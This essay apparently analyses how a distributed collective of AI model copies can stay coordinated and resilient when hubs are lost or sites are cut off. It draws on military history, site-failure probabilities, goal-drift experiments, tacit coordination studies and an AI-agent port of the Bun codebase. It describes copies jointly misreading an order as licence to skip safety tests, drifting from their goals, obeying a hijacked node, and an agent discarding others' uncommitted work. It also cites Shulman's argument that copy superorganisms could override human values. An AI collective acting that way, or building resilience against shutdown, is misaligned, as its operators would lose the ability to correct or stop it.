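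Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Some blame Kluck for disobeying, others Moltke for failing to control his armies, and others Bülow and Hentsch for retreating too soon. Gerhard Ritter argued in *The Schlieffen Plan* (1956) that the plan behind the invasion had always been a reckless gamble. Martin van Creveld concluded in *Supplying War* (1977) that the advance would probably have run out of supplies and strength even if Germany had won the battle. The French had also moved troops west by rail. If Ritter or van Creveld is right, better communication might have prevented the gap without changing the outcome of the campaign.

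Moshe Dayan described a similar problem in Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956. He had given his brigades distant targets and great independence, and once a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. He later wrote that his army's capacity for misadventure was "limitless" without a strong controlling hand.

The U.S. Army manual gives a more successful example. In July 1943, strong winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers over Sicily, far from their planned landing zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they found, cut telephone lines and blocked roads. The highest German estimates were ten times the actual number of attackers. The paratroopers' work was closer to pooled than that of the armies at the Marne, because each cut line or blocked road helped the invasion whether or not another group succeeded.

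That difference fits Thompson's theory, but two chosen cases cannot confirm it. The manual's account of Sicily draws on a popular military website, and writers on doctrine naturally choose memorable successes, while critics of decentralization choose failures. To measure how well mission command works, historians would need to list all the units that lost contact in a war, including those where nothing notable happened, and compare them with similar units under detailed orders, allowing for differences in numbers, supplies and luck.

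### Officers and copies

Armies spend years building the trust and common habits that mission command relies on. Copies of one model have the same training from the start, so they should rarely disagree about what "delay" means. They also have no careers to protect, although training could still leave them too eager to ask permission or too reluctant to admit a mistake.

A copy cut off from the hub can predict the hub's decisions better than an officer can predict a general's, by asking what it would do in the hub's place. Its prediction may be wrong if the hub has information the cluster lacks. Identical copies can also reach different answers because of small differences in their prompts, as Xie and colleagues found when agents chose different ways of working together.

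It is also easier to check that AI clusters understand their instructions. In 1864, Ulysses S. Grant asked William Sherman to send back a plan for his part of a campaign, and Sherman's reply six days later showed that he understood its purpose. A hub could do the same with every cluster in minutes. It could also repeat Shattuck's experiment before each separation, giving the clusters hundreds of invented surprises and rewriting any instruction that they interpreted differently.

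Such a test would not reveal a mistake that all the copies share. Suppose each of ten clusters has a 90% chance of reading an order correctly. If they read it independently, like ten very different officers, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%, and the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they always read it the same way, those chances rise to 90% and 10%. Copies therefore coordinate much better on average, but are far more likely to all be wrong at once.

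The hub is also a copy, so it may make the same mistake and find nothing wrong with the clusters' answers. For example, if a company asked for a product "as soon as possible", every copy might decide that this justified skipping safety tests. The clusters would then do what the hub intended, but not what the company intended. A different model, or a person who knows what the company wants, would be more likely to notice the mistake. That reviewer would have to check the order before the clusters lost contact, and would sometimes object to a correct interpretation.

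## What happens when a hub is lost or a node is cut off?

Spreading a collective across several sites protects it only if the remaining sites can keep working after one is lost. A hub that the other sites can't work without removes this protection. Shared software, power or cables can also remove it, because one fault may then stop several sites at once.

### Five sites and one hub

Suppose a collective has five sites and can continue with any three. Each site has a 0.8 chance of surviving a dangerous period, such as a war, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* sites survive is

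P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* sites from five. This gives 0.205 for three sites, 0.410 for four and 0.328 for five, a total of 0.942. A single site has a 0.8 chance, so dispersal cuts the risk of failure from 20% to about 6%.

Now suppose that one site is a hub that the others cannot work without. The hub and at least two of the other four sites must survive. The chance of this is 0.8 × 0.973, or 0.778, which is lower than for a single site. Adding more ordinary sites barely helps, because the chance can never exceed the hub's own 0.8.

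Letting more than one site serve as the hub solves most of the problem. With two such sites, the chance rises to 0.922. With three, it returns to 0.942, because any three surviving sites must include at least one that can serve as the hub.

Even an unreliable replacement is worth having. If the surviving sites manage to replace a lost hub with probability *s*, the collective's chance is

0.778 + 0.164s

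A replacement that works one time in seven is enough to beat a single site, and one that works nine times in ten gives 0.926.

All these figures assume that the sites fail independently. If some common cause also has a 0.1 chance of destroying everything, the original 0.942 falls to 0.848, and no number of extra sites can raise it above 0.9. Building four more sites, making nine of which any five are enough, would raise it to 0.882, but removing the common cause would restore it to 0.942.

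| Arrangement | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|
| One site | 0.800 |
| Five sites, any three suffice | 0.942 |
| The same, but one hub must survive | 0.778 |
| The same, with two possible hubs | 0.922 |
| Any three suffice, but a common cause can destroy all five | 0.848 |

### Two zones out of three

Drone strikes on Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in March 2026 showed how independent sites can fail together. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are data centres with separate power, cooling and networks. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* explains that a region can survive the loss of one zone. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates region. A third strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Several large banks and the delivery company Careem reported disruptions.

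If each zone had an independent 1% chance of failing each year, a region would lose two or more zones about once in 3,400 years. That figure means little in a war, because an enemy that can reach one zone can probably reach its neighbours.

Goel (2026) reported in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* that the surviving zone kept running, but that some of its services were indirectly affected. AWS gave priority to restoring its main storage and database services because many others depend on them. Those services are hubs in the sense used here, but they are programs, so a designer who looks only at a map of the buildings would miss them.

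In March, AWS advised customers to back up their data immediately and recover from copies in other regions. Six months later, it announced that it could not restart several of the sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customer data were permanently lost. A collective can start a new hub on other chips, but it cannot recreate records that existed only at the old one.

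Deliberate attacks also differ from accidents because attackers choose important targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there, and AWS declined to comment. Suppose attackers concentrate on the hub of the five-site collective, so that it has a 0.4 chance of survival and each of the others has 0.9. The average is still 0.8, but a collective that needs this hub now has only a 0.399 chance of continuing. If any site can replace the hub, the chance is 0.967, higher than when the attackers spread their efforts evenly.

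### Software, power and cables

A software fault can disrupt a wider area than a drone strike. On 12 June 2025, a faulty policy update crashed a program that Google's cloud uses to check requests. According to Google's incident report, the update contained blank fields the program could not handle, and the system copied it to every region within seconds. Services failed around the world without any physical damage to the data centers.

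A collective can reduce this risk by updating one site first and waiting before it updates the rest. A bad update then affects only that site. Sites run different versions during the delay, so the designers have to make sure that old and new versions can work together.

Power and communications failures can affect a whole region at once. The electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, so sites in Madrid and Lisbon would have needed their generators at the same time. In September 2025, damage to several undersea cables in the Red Sea forced Microsoft to send cloud traffic by longer routes, which slowed users' connections but did not cut them off. A second cable adds little protection if it runs through the same narrow strait as the first.

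### How concentrated is AI computing?

Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of power for computing. The five largest account for 4.4 GW, or 28%. The main database lists the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 946 MW. With either figure, the top five account for more than a quarter of the total. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

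Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September that the 86 sites then in the database held 44% of the world's AI computing. If the five largest sites have about the same share of computing as of power, they hold very roughly an eighth of the world's total. Losing one would seriously disrupt its users' work but leave most of the world's capacity running.

Concentrated ownership is more worrying for a collective that wants independent sites. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing from cloud companies. A collective could therefore rent ten distant sites and still depend on one company's login system.

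Location also matters. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, and most of the state shares one grid. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) finds that the United States has about 75% of the computing in a sample that covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Epoch AI finds that the most computing at any one site doubles every seven months, and Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin would have about 2,263 MW by 2028.

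Surviving sites can take over some jobs more easily than others. Cruzes rates batch analysis as the easiest work to move and training as the hardest, because few places have enough power, cooling and network capacity for it. The coordinating hub's work of dividing tasks and combining results needs far fewer chips than training a large model. A collective should therefore keep its hub separate from its largest training cluster, so that it can replace the hub quickly even when it cannot replace the cluster.

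### Two halves of a broken network

When a link breaks, both sides keep running, and neither can tell whether the other has been destroyed. Suppose the hub is at site A, and a break separates A and B from C, D and E. C, D and E may conclude that A is gone and choose a new hub. If A continues to give orders, the collective has two hubs that can make conflicting commitments.

Engineers often prevent this with a lease, which is permission that expires unless others renew it. In this example, the hub needs a majority of the five sites, including itself, to renew its authority every ten minutes:

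1. The link breaks, and A can get renewals only from itself and B.
2. A's lease runs out. It stops making joint commitments, although A and B continue their local work.
3. C, D and E wait for ten minutes and a little longer, in case their clocks differ from A's.
4. They choose C as the new hub. They can do this safely because two groups of three cannot exist among five sites.

If the network breaks into groups of two, two and one, no site can act as hub until some of the links return. If a disaster destroys three sites, neither of the other two can act as hub, even though they may have enough chips to do useful work, because they cannot tell a disaster from a broken link. The people who run the collective can investigate and, if the sites are gone, change the number needed for a majority.

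A lease settles who has authority, but the copies' contexts and memories still diverge while they are apart. Suppose two sides of a collective that is developing a battery lose contact for a month. One side learns that the preferred material is scarce and switches to a different one. The other side, unaware of the shortage, reasonably signs a contract for a factory that can use only the first material.

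The two plans cannot simply be merged when contact returns, so the sides should first exchange their findings and a list of commitments they cannot undo. The hub can then make a new plan from the combined facts, treating the factory contract as a fixed cost or paying to cancel it. Both sides should avoid new commitments until the new plan is ready.

This can take a lot of reading. If each side has 1,000 instances and each instance records 2,000 tokens a day, a month produces 60 million tokens per side. An agent that can read 50,000 tokens at a time would need 1,200 batches to get through one side's records. The collective therefore has to rely on summaries, which may leave out something vital.

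### Goal drift

A node that is out of contact may also gradually depart from its instructions, a problem known as goal drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated hedge fund. The instructions told an agent to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to invest in companies with low emissions. The researchers measured drift as

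drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profitable stocks − money in low-emission stocks) / total budget

An agent with 75% of its budget in profitable stocks and 25% in low-emission ones scores 0.25. A score of 0 means it has followed the instructions completely.

Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed little or no drift from its goal. The researchers then gave other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and asked them to continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

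If a hub restarts a lost node's work by giving a fresh copy the old node's full record, the copy could inherit the old node's mistakes along with its knowledge. It is safer to start the copy with the original instructions and add only the facts and commitments from the record.

A second test resembles a node that receives a new plan after a long absence. Agents had to minimize emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximizing profit. In the hardest version, they took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after it should have switched. Most recognized the new goal and spent new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. A node could similarly accept a new plan but keep commitments from the old one, so the hub should check what the node still owns and runs as well as what it intends to do.

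The experiments were small, with ten runs per test and one drifted record per handover. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results are weak evidence of how current models would behave if cut off for a month, which could involve many thousands of steps.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the goal disappears from an agent's later contexts. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent loses track of what it refers to. An agent told to protect a customer's database might forget the job in the first case and protect the wrong database in the second. Repeating the goal every day helps with commitment drift but may not help with binding drift.

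*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that drift is hard to detect because it builds up through actions that each look reasonable. An agent may waste much of its effort before a final check, so the paper proposes a second agent that watches the work and corrects it. A node would need this supervisor on site, since it couldn't reach one at the hub while cut off.

### Choosing the same thing without talking

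Separated nodes sometimes have to make matching choices, such as trying the same backup channel at the same time when their usual one fails. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often manage this by choosing an option that stands out, called a focal point. Suppose two strangers will win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. They have a 1% chance if they choose at random, but many people pick 1, 50 or 100, which makes a match more likely.

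*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each group's score is the chance that two of its answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. On a question with five options, a score of 2.50 means that two answers match half the time. When asked to coordinate on the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, three versions of Meta's Llama scored 2.50, and two versions of Qwen scored 2.14.

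That is impressive for strangers but poor for a collective. If two clusters have a 50% chance of choosing the same option, five clusters have only a 16% chance of all doing so, assuming one option is the favourite and the others are equally popular.

Telling the models how to choose may help them coordinate. One question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first, which did not help them coordinate because the researchers had shuffled the list. When told to choose the option most different from the rest, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Giving the models more time to reason did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse.

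A collective should therefore agree on a rule before its clusters lose contact. With the rule "choose the first option in alphabetical order", every cluster would make the same choice if they all had the same list. Such a rule works well when the clusters only need to match, as when picking a channel to try, but it is a bad way to choose a factory site, where the quality of the site also matters.

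Groups of models can also form new conventions quickly once they can interact. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents met repeatedly and tried to agree on a name for something. Five of the models needed between 75 and 129 interactions when each agent saw the options in a different order. A classical model of the same game, with much simpler agents, needs about 2,000. Copies that developed different habits during a partition could perhaps return to a shared one within hours, though a half-built product is much harder to change than a name.

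### Copies as a superorganism

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives a reason to expect copies to work together much better than people do. It considers software emulations of human brains, which would be easy to copy, and argues that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The Oxford Martin School's announcement of a talk by Shulman, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), extends the argument to other copyable software and compares such groups to social insects.

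If every copy in a group protects its own existence, the group has to bargain before it can close a failing project or reassign its chips. A competing group whose copies accept deletion when that helps the rest can move resources faster and waste less, so it grows and can fill its new capacity with copies of its most useful members. By this argument, cooperative groups would replace the others over time.

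This would help a hybrid in a crisis. An old hub would give up authority without resisting, and a cluster would give up its chips for more urgent work. Shulman thought superorganisms might help solve global coordination problems, but that their greater capacities and internal coordination could also increase the risk of overriding human values. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson treats Shulman's paper as supporting the idea that a single mind with well-integrated beliefs and values may soon rule the world.

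Divergence is the most obvious objection. Shulman expected copies to diverge after copying, and a copy willing to sacrifice for the group may still not know what the group needs. In the battery example, both sides could be completely loyal and still ruin each other's plans. A collective can limit divergence by regularly restarting its instances from a tested saved state, but the instances then lose whatever they learned after it was saved.

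Loyalty also makes corruption more dangerous. Selfish members would object to harmful orders, but a copy that gives up its resources whenever the group asks will also give them up when a faulty or hijacked node asks. A signature can prove which node sent an order, but not that the node's reasoning is sound.

Rare errors also add up. Suppose five nodes each send a daily summary to the other four, and one message in 10,000 contains a serious mistake. The nodes exchange 7,300 messages a year, so the chance of at least one serious mistake in that year is about 52%. Automatic checks can catch accidental changes in transit, but they will miss a mistake the sender made before sending the message. Nodes should therefore ask for independent confirmation of any order that would destroy data or give up a site, even if the order comes from a trusted copy.

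Shulman's argument is also about what competition would eventually favour. Today, developers choose which models to copy, and they may select for obedience to users or low cost rather than loyalty to other copies. The argument is therefore better evidence about what a mature collective might become than about how current models would behave after a link breaks.

### Identical copies or different models?

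Identical copies of a model may all crash on the same unusual input or make the same mistakes, so it seems natural to use several different models.

The gain depends on how much spare capacity the collective has. Suppose again that any three of five sites are enough to continue, and that each model has a 10% chance of a fault that stops every site using it. Two models offer little protection, because at least three sites must use the same one, and a fault in it leaves at most two working. With three models, the sites can be split two, two and one, so the collective can survive a fault in any one model if the remaining sites keep working. The table gives the collective's chance of continuing at two levels of local reliability.

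| Models in use | Each site survives with probability 0.8 | Each site survives with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.848 | 0.899 |
| Two (three sites and two) | 0.809 | 0.886 |
| Three (two sites, two and one) | 0.836 | 0.947 |

Using three models is slightly worse than using one when local losses are common, because more models mean more chances that one fails, and after a fault stops two sites, the other three must all survive. When local losses are rare, using three models cuts the risk of failure almost in half. The figures assume that faults in different models are independent, which is optimistic because developers train on similar data and use similar chips.

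Agreement is also harder to reach between different models. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinate substantially better than mixed groups. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) reports that groups of models can split into cliques with separate conventions, and that some mixed groups fail to agree even when their members interact often. How well a model coordinates with its own copies does not predict how well it will coordinate with other models.

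This suggests using different models where catching mistakes matters more than agreement. One model could do most of the work at every site, so that clusters work the same way and can easily replace each other. A second model at each site could check irreversible commitments, watch for drift, and keep essential work going if the main model failed. It would need regular practice at running the collective, since an untested backup may fail when it is first needed.

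## Which strategic tasks can be split this way?

A collective that wants a lasting lead over its rivals has to do many kinds of work, and some suit distant clusters much better than others. Four questions help to sort them:

- How much of the exchange between agents stays inside one cluster?
- How old can a cluster's information about the others be before its decisions suffer?
- Does the work need an exclusive resource, such as the only telescope, or a commitment that nobody can reverse?
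- If the collective loses a site, can another site redo the work?

| Task | Exchange that stays local | Tolerable age of information | Exclusive resources and commitments | Can another site redo lost work? | How well it splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Most, within one line of inquiry | Hours to days | Very large experiments | Usually, if the best results are stored elsewhere | Well, with diminishing returns |
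| Large software projects | Most, once interfaces are fixed | Hours | Shared formats, releases | Yes | Well, if good tests exist |
| Information gathering and analysis | Nearly all collection, little synthesis | Hours to weeks | Few | Yes, unless the source has gone | Collection well, synthesis poorly |
| Production and logistics | Most daily control | Minutes to days | Scarce parts, transport, contracts | Plans yes, goods no | Well, apart from bottlenecks |
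| Negotiation and persuasion | Nearly all | Minutes for promises, days for background | Promises and contracts | Often not | Conversations well, commitments poorly |
| A fast contest with one opponent | Reactions, but not the overall plan | Seconds to minutes | Changes of overall plan | No | Poorly |
| Simultaneous action | Preparation | Days for a fixed plan, almost none for a late change | The action itself | No | Well if planned early, poorly if not |

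These ratings are judgements, and they assume agents that work at today's speeds. Experiments with AI agents support parts of the first three rows, although none placed the agents at distant sites. A mathematical proof supports the last row. The ratings for production, negotiation and contests are based on reasoning alone.

### Research

Research is easy to split across fields that have little in common. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a hypothetical developer that spends the same sum on each of a hundred fields, with no instruction except to make important progress. A cluster working on batteries would need little from one working on vaccines. Extra researchers help much less on a single problem, because they repeat each other's work or wait for the same result.

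Economists often describe this penalty with an exponent, λ. If a collective multiplies its researchers by N, research speeds up by a factor of

N^λ

With λ = 1 there is no penalty. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* treats λ = 0.4 as a strong penalty, since 50 times as many workers would then make research only about five times as fast. In a related online discussion, one forecaster gave a median of about 0.55 but also found 0.4 plausible. A thousandfold increase in researchers would make research 16 times as fast at λ = 0.4 and 45 times as fast at 0.55.

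These numbers are little more than informed guesses. The forecasters were not sure they were estimating the same thing, since some seemed to include the shortage of chips for experiments in the exponent and others did not. They also doubted that one value could hold from a single researcher to a thousand.

A strong penalty makes the loss of a site less serious. If ten equal sites share the research, λ is 0.4, and the surviving sites can continue any line of work, losing one site slows progress by only about 4%, and losing five slows it by 24%. But the same penalty makes isolation harmful. According to another comment on the post, 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each. If ten sites never communicated and made exactly the same discoveries, they would progress only 40% as fast as one organization of the same total size.

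Experiments suggest that some isolation is useful. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 difficult tasks, such as speeding up programs for AI chips and writing formal proofs. Each agent had 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt. A group of 100 agents could work alone, in ten separate teams of ten, or as one team. Teammates shared notes on a forum, but separate teams shared nothing. Only the best result counted.

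The ten teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat the single large team by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where one was tried. The ten-team arrangement resembles a hybrid with free exchange inside clusters and none between them.

Wang and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. If the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

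μ + σ·a(N)

where a(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a task about classifying data, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best is therefore

100 lone agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7

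10 teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The model gives the teams an advantage of about 13%, and the measured advantage was 17%. Working in teams raises the average score, and ten teams have ten chances at an unusually high one, while a single team of 100 has only one. Large size also seems to lower performance, since scores fell on all four tasks when Wang and colleagues enlarged a team from 64 agents to 100. They cite earlier findings that large groups tend to settle on one solution and stop exploring. This is a reason to keep clusters separate even if distance and disasters are not a concern.

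The result depends on having a program that can pick out the best attempt, and on needing only that one. When discoveries build on each other, clusters have to share them. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that researcher agents with shared experience and specialized roles produced chip programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from independent agents. Sharing without specialized roles did worse than sharing with them in every comparison, and according to the paper, indiscriminate sharing can make agents settle too early on one approach. Occasional exchange of results between clusters with different assignments therefore seems better than constant contact or none.

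Research is also fairly easy to resume after a loss. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deleted the notes and history of teams of four agents and restarted them with only their best solution. The restarted teams did 10% better on average than four agents that worked separately and kept their histories. In a direct comparison on a programming problem, teams that had stopped improving gained 9.2% after a restart but only 1.4% if they continued, and the restart cost less. Agents with long histories had been making smaller and smaller changes.

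A collective that stores each cluster's best solution elsewhere may therefore lose little when a cluster fails. But Tan and colleagues ran each test only three times, on problems where the best solution contains most of what the agents have learned. If a chemistry cluster failed and only its best compound was stored elsewhere, the collective would lose the cluster's list of 10,000 failed compounds, which is valuable in itself.

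Some delays remain no matter how many researchers there are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some steps must wait for earlier ones. Suppose five experiments each need half of a collective's chips for a week. If they are independent, the collective can finish them in three weeks. If each depends on the result of the one before, they take five weeks, even with more chips. The clusters also need a common schedule for experiments of this size, because only two can run at once.

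*AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for how the performance P of a research system depends on its number of agents, N, and its working time, t:

P = 100g/(g + 1), where g = α·log(γt + 1)·log(βN + 1)

The constants α, β and γ come from experiments. Because both logarithms grow slowly, each doubling of agents or time eventually adds less than the one before. The two factors are multiplied, so even many agents achieve little in a very short time. The formula is convenient for planning, but it is weak evidence for diminishing returns because they are built into its chosen form.

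Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that forecasts of rapid AI progress have neglected how many researchers a project can use at once. If this capacity grows more slowly than the number of AI researchers, progress accelerates less than the usual models predict and may stop accelerating. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from AI researchers because they can share code and records without years of training. But copies of the same AI also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

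He says researchers have barely studied this capacity, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time. The experiments with teams of up to 100 come close to this, but those teams are far smaller than a collective of 10,000.

### Large software projects: the port of Bun

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days under one engineer's supervision, and estimates that it would have taken three engineers about a year. The agents worked in about 50 workflows, automated loops in which agents write, review and correct code, with up to 64 agents at a time. The translation would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

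The account is not independent, because Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used. Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Willison (2026), a software blogger, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool, which runs on Bun.

The project was unusually easy to split because each old file showed exactly what its replacement had to do. The agents also had tests that worked for both versions, with more than a million individual checks. An agent could translate a file without asking what the others were doing, and the tests would later show whether the parts worked together.

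The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner and the model spent about three hours writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust. Agents also made a table of how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory.
2. After a trial with three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new version, two looked for mistakes and another made corrections.
3. Agents reorganized the code into about 100 components and removed circular dependencies between them. This revealed about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among 64 agents by component.
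4. Agents ran the tests and fixed the failures. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Much of the coordination came from the guide and the table, which answered common questions in advance so that agents could make matching choices without talking to each other. A hub could send such documents to distant clusters just as easily.

The translation step was the easiest to split, but it was a small part of the work. On 4 May alone, the agents added nearly 800,000 lines of code, none of which worked yet. They spent most of the next ten days getting the parts to work together. They did much of this in parallel too, but each fix could affect other components, so the agents needed more recent information about each other's changes.

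Even agents working on separate files interfered with each other. About two minutes after the full translation began, one agent set aside unfinished changes in a folder they all shared, another restored them, and a command then discarded uncommitted work. Sumner banned such commands and later divided the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code.

Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced and the tests missed, mostly in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust removed a safety check from the finished program, along with a necessary update that the Zig version performed inside the check. The reviewers, which were copies of the same model as the writers, also missed this fault.

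The project is evidence that such work can be split, but not that it would go as well at distant sites, because all the agents' files were on one rented server. The four groups already had separate copies of the code, so four clusters could probably have done the translation with little loss. They would have needed to combine their changes more often once the components had to work together.

A new program would be harder to split because it has no old version to copy. The collective would first have to design the interfaces and write the tests, preferably in one cluster, and a mistake at that stage would affect every other cluster's work.

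### Information gathering and analysis

Collecting information is one of the easiest tasks to spread across clusters. They can read different archives or watch different markets, and stale information usually does no worse than lead two of them to read the same document. *W&D* (2026) found that even a single agent answered difficult research questions better and in fewer steps when it ran several searches at once. The best schedule began with many searches and narrowed to a few, but current models could not work out a good schedule on their own.

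Synthesis is harder to split because a conclusion may depend on details from several places. Sending all the documents to one cluster is easy, but reading them may take too long, as happens when two sides of a collective merge their records after a partition.

Collectors should therefore send summaries along with the full documents. Analysts in one cluster can start with the summaries and search the originals when something looks odd. This reduces the risk of losing a vital clue that a collector left out of a summary, though an analyst still has to suspect that the clue exists.

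The records also need to show where each claim came from. Otherwise, if three clusters read three newspapers that all copied the same story, the analysts might count it as three independent confirmations. Most lost work is easy to redo, except when a source has disappeared or a cluster was recording an event that will not happen again.

### Production and logistics

A factory needs quick local control because instructions from another continent would reach a robot arm too late. Distant factories mostly depend on each other through supplies, transport and customers, which can be planned over hours or days. Bottlenecks are the exception. If ten factories make motors and their only supplier provides 1,000 magnets a day, better local control cannot raise total output above what those magnets allow.

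Giving each factory a fixed share of 100 magnets a day is a simple solution, much like escrow for a budget. Stale information can make a shortage worse. If every factory hears that magnets are scarce and orders extra, the supplier sees demand that does not exist.

Stocks can replace some communication, but they are expensive. If demand at the ten factories varies independently and by the same amount, ten separate reserves must total √10, or about 3.2, times the size of one shared reserve that gives the same protection. A collective can recreate a lost production plan from its records in minutes, but replacing a destroyed factory may take years.

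### Negotiation and persuasion

One instance can usually handle a conversation alone, so a collective could hold thousands of conversations at once from any number of sites. But the people it talks to may compare answers, and a collective that gives them conflicting ones will lose their trust. Promises are the hardest part. If two clusters each grant a different company the exclusive right to sell a product in France, the collective will have to break at least one promise.

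Some limits can be set in advance. For example, each cluster might deal only with its own countries and accept nothing below a minimum price. Agents can also make offers subject to final approval, so the collective can still withdraw them.

The hub may not need much capacity to handle the rest. If 10,000 conversations each need one approval a day, and each approval takes an agent 30 seconds, four copies of the hub's agent can do the work. The copies must share one up-to-date record of promises, and clusters that lose contact with the hub have to stop making exclusive promises.

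Bargaining also depends on timely news. Once one supplier accepts a low price, agents can use that in talks with the others, but a cluster that hears about it a day late may have already agreed to pay more. If a conversation is interrupted, the collective can't start the relationship over, even if it restores the transcript.

### A fast contest

A contest with one adaptive opponent is probably the hardest of the seven tasks to split. The opponent watches what the collective does and changes its own approach, so information loses value quickly. Defending a computer network and managing a crisis are both like this.

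Suppose each branch of a bank has a cluster that watches for fraud, and a fraudster tries the same new trick at a different branch every ten minutes. If the clusters share what they learn only once an hour, the trick could work at six branches before the others hear about it. If the first branch to notice sends an alert within a minute, the trick may work only once. Clusters facing an opponent should report important changes immediately instead of waiting for the next synchronization.

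Local clusters can safely take quick steps that are easy to reverse, such as delaying a suspicious payment. Closing the whole payment system would harm every customer, so that decision should depend on reports from many branches. The opponent may also cause a false alarm at one branch to draw attention away from another, and a single cluster would have trouble recognizing this trick.

For today's agents, distance matters less than the time needed to write a new plan. At 100 tokens a second, a 5,000-token plan takes 50 seconds to write. Collecting reports and sending out the plan over 10,000 km adds only about 0.1 seconds. If agents were a thousand times faster, writing the plan would take 50 ms but the travel would still take about 100 ms, so a rival at a single site could change its plans three times as often.

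Broken links are a more immediate danger than slow ones. A cluster that has lost contact can keep reacting, but it can't tell whether the overall plan has changed. Its reactions may be reasonable locally and still leave a gap, as Kluck's did at the Marne. An opponent has a reason to interfere with the links to create such gaps, and the collective can't redo a contest it has lost.

### Simultaneous action and the coordinated attack problem

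Clusters in different places can act at the same moment without any contact in the meantime if they agree on a time beforehand. For example, if ten clusters have to switch their shared records to a new format at noon on Friday, accurate clocks are enough once they have all confirmed the plan.

Clusters run into problems when they have to make or change such a plan over links that may fail. Halpern and Moses (1990) analyse the classic example, the coordinated attack problem, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who may be captured on the way.

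1. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. A cannot tell whether it has arrived, so A will not attack without a reply.
2. General B receives the message and sends a reply. B cannot tell whether the reply has arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it.
3. A receives the reply and confirms it. Now A cannot tell whether the confirmation has arrived, and knows that B is waiting for it.

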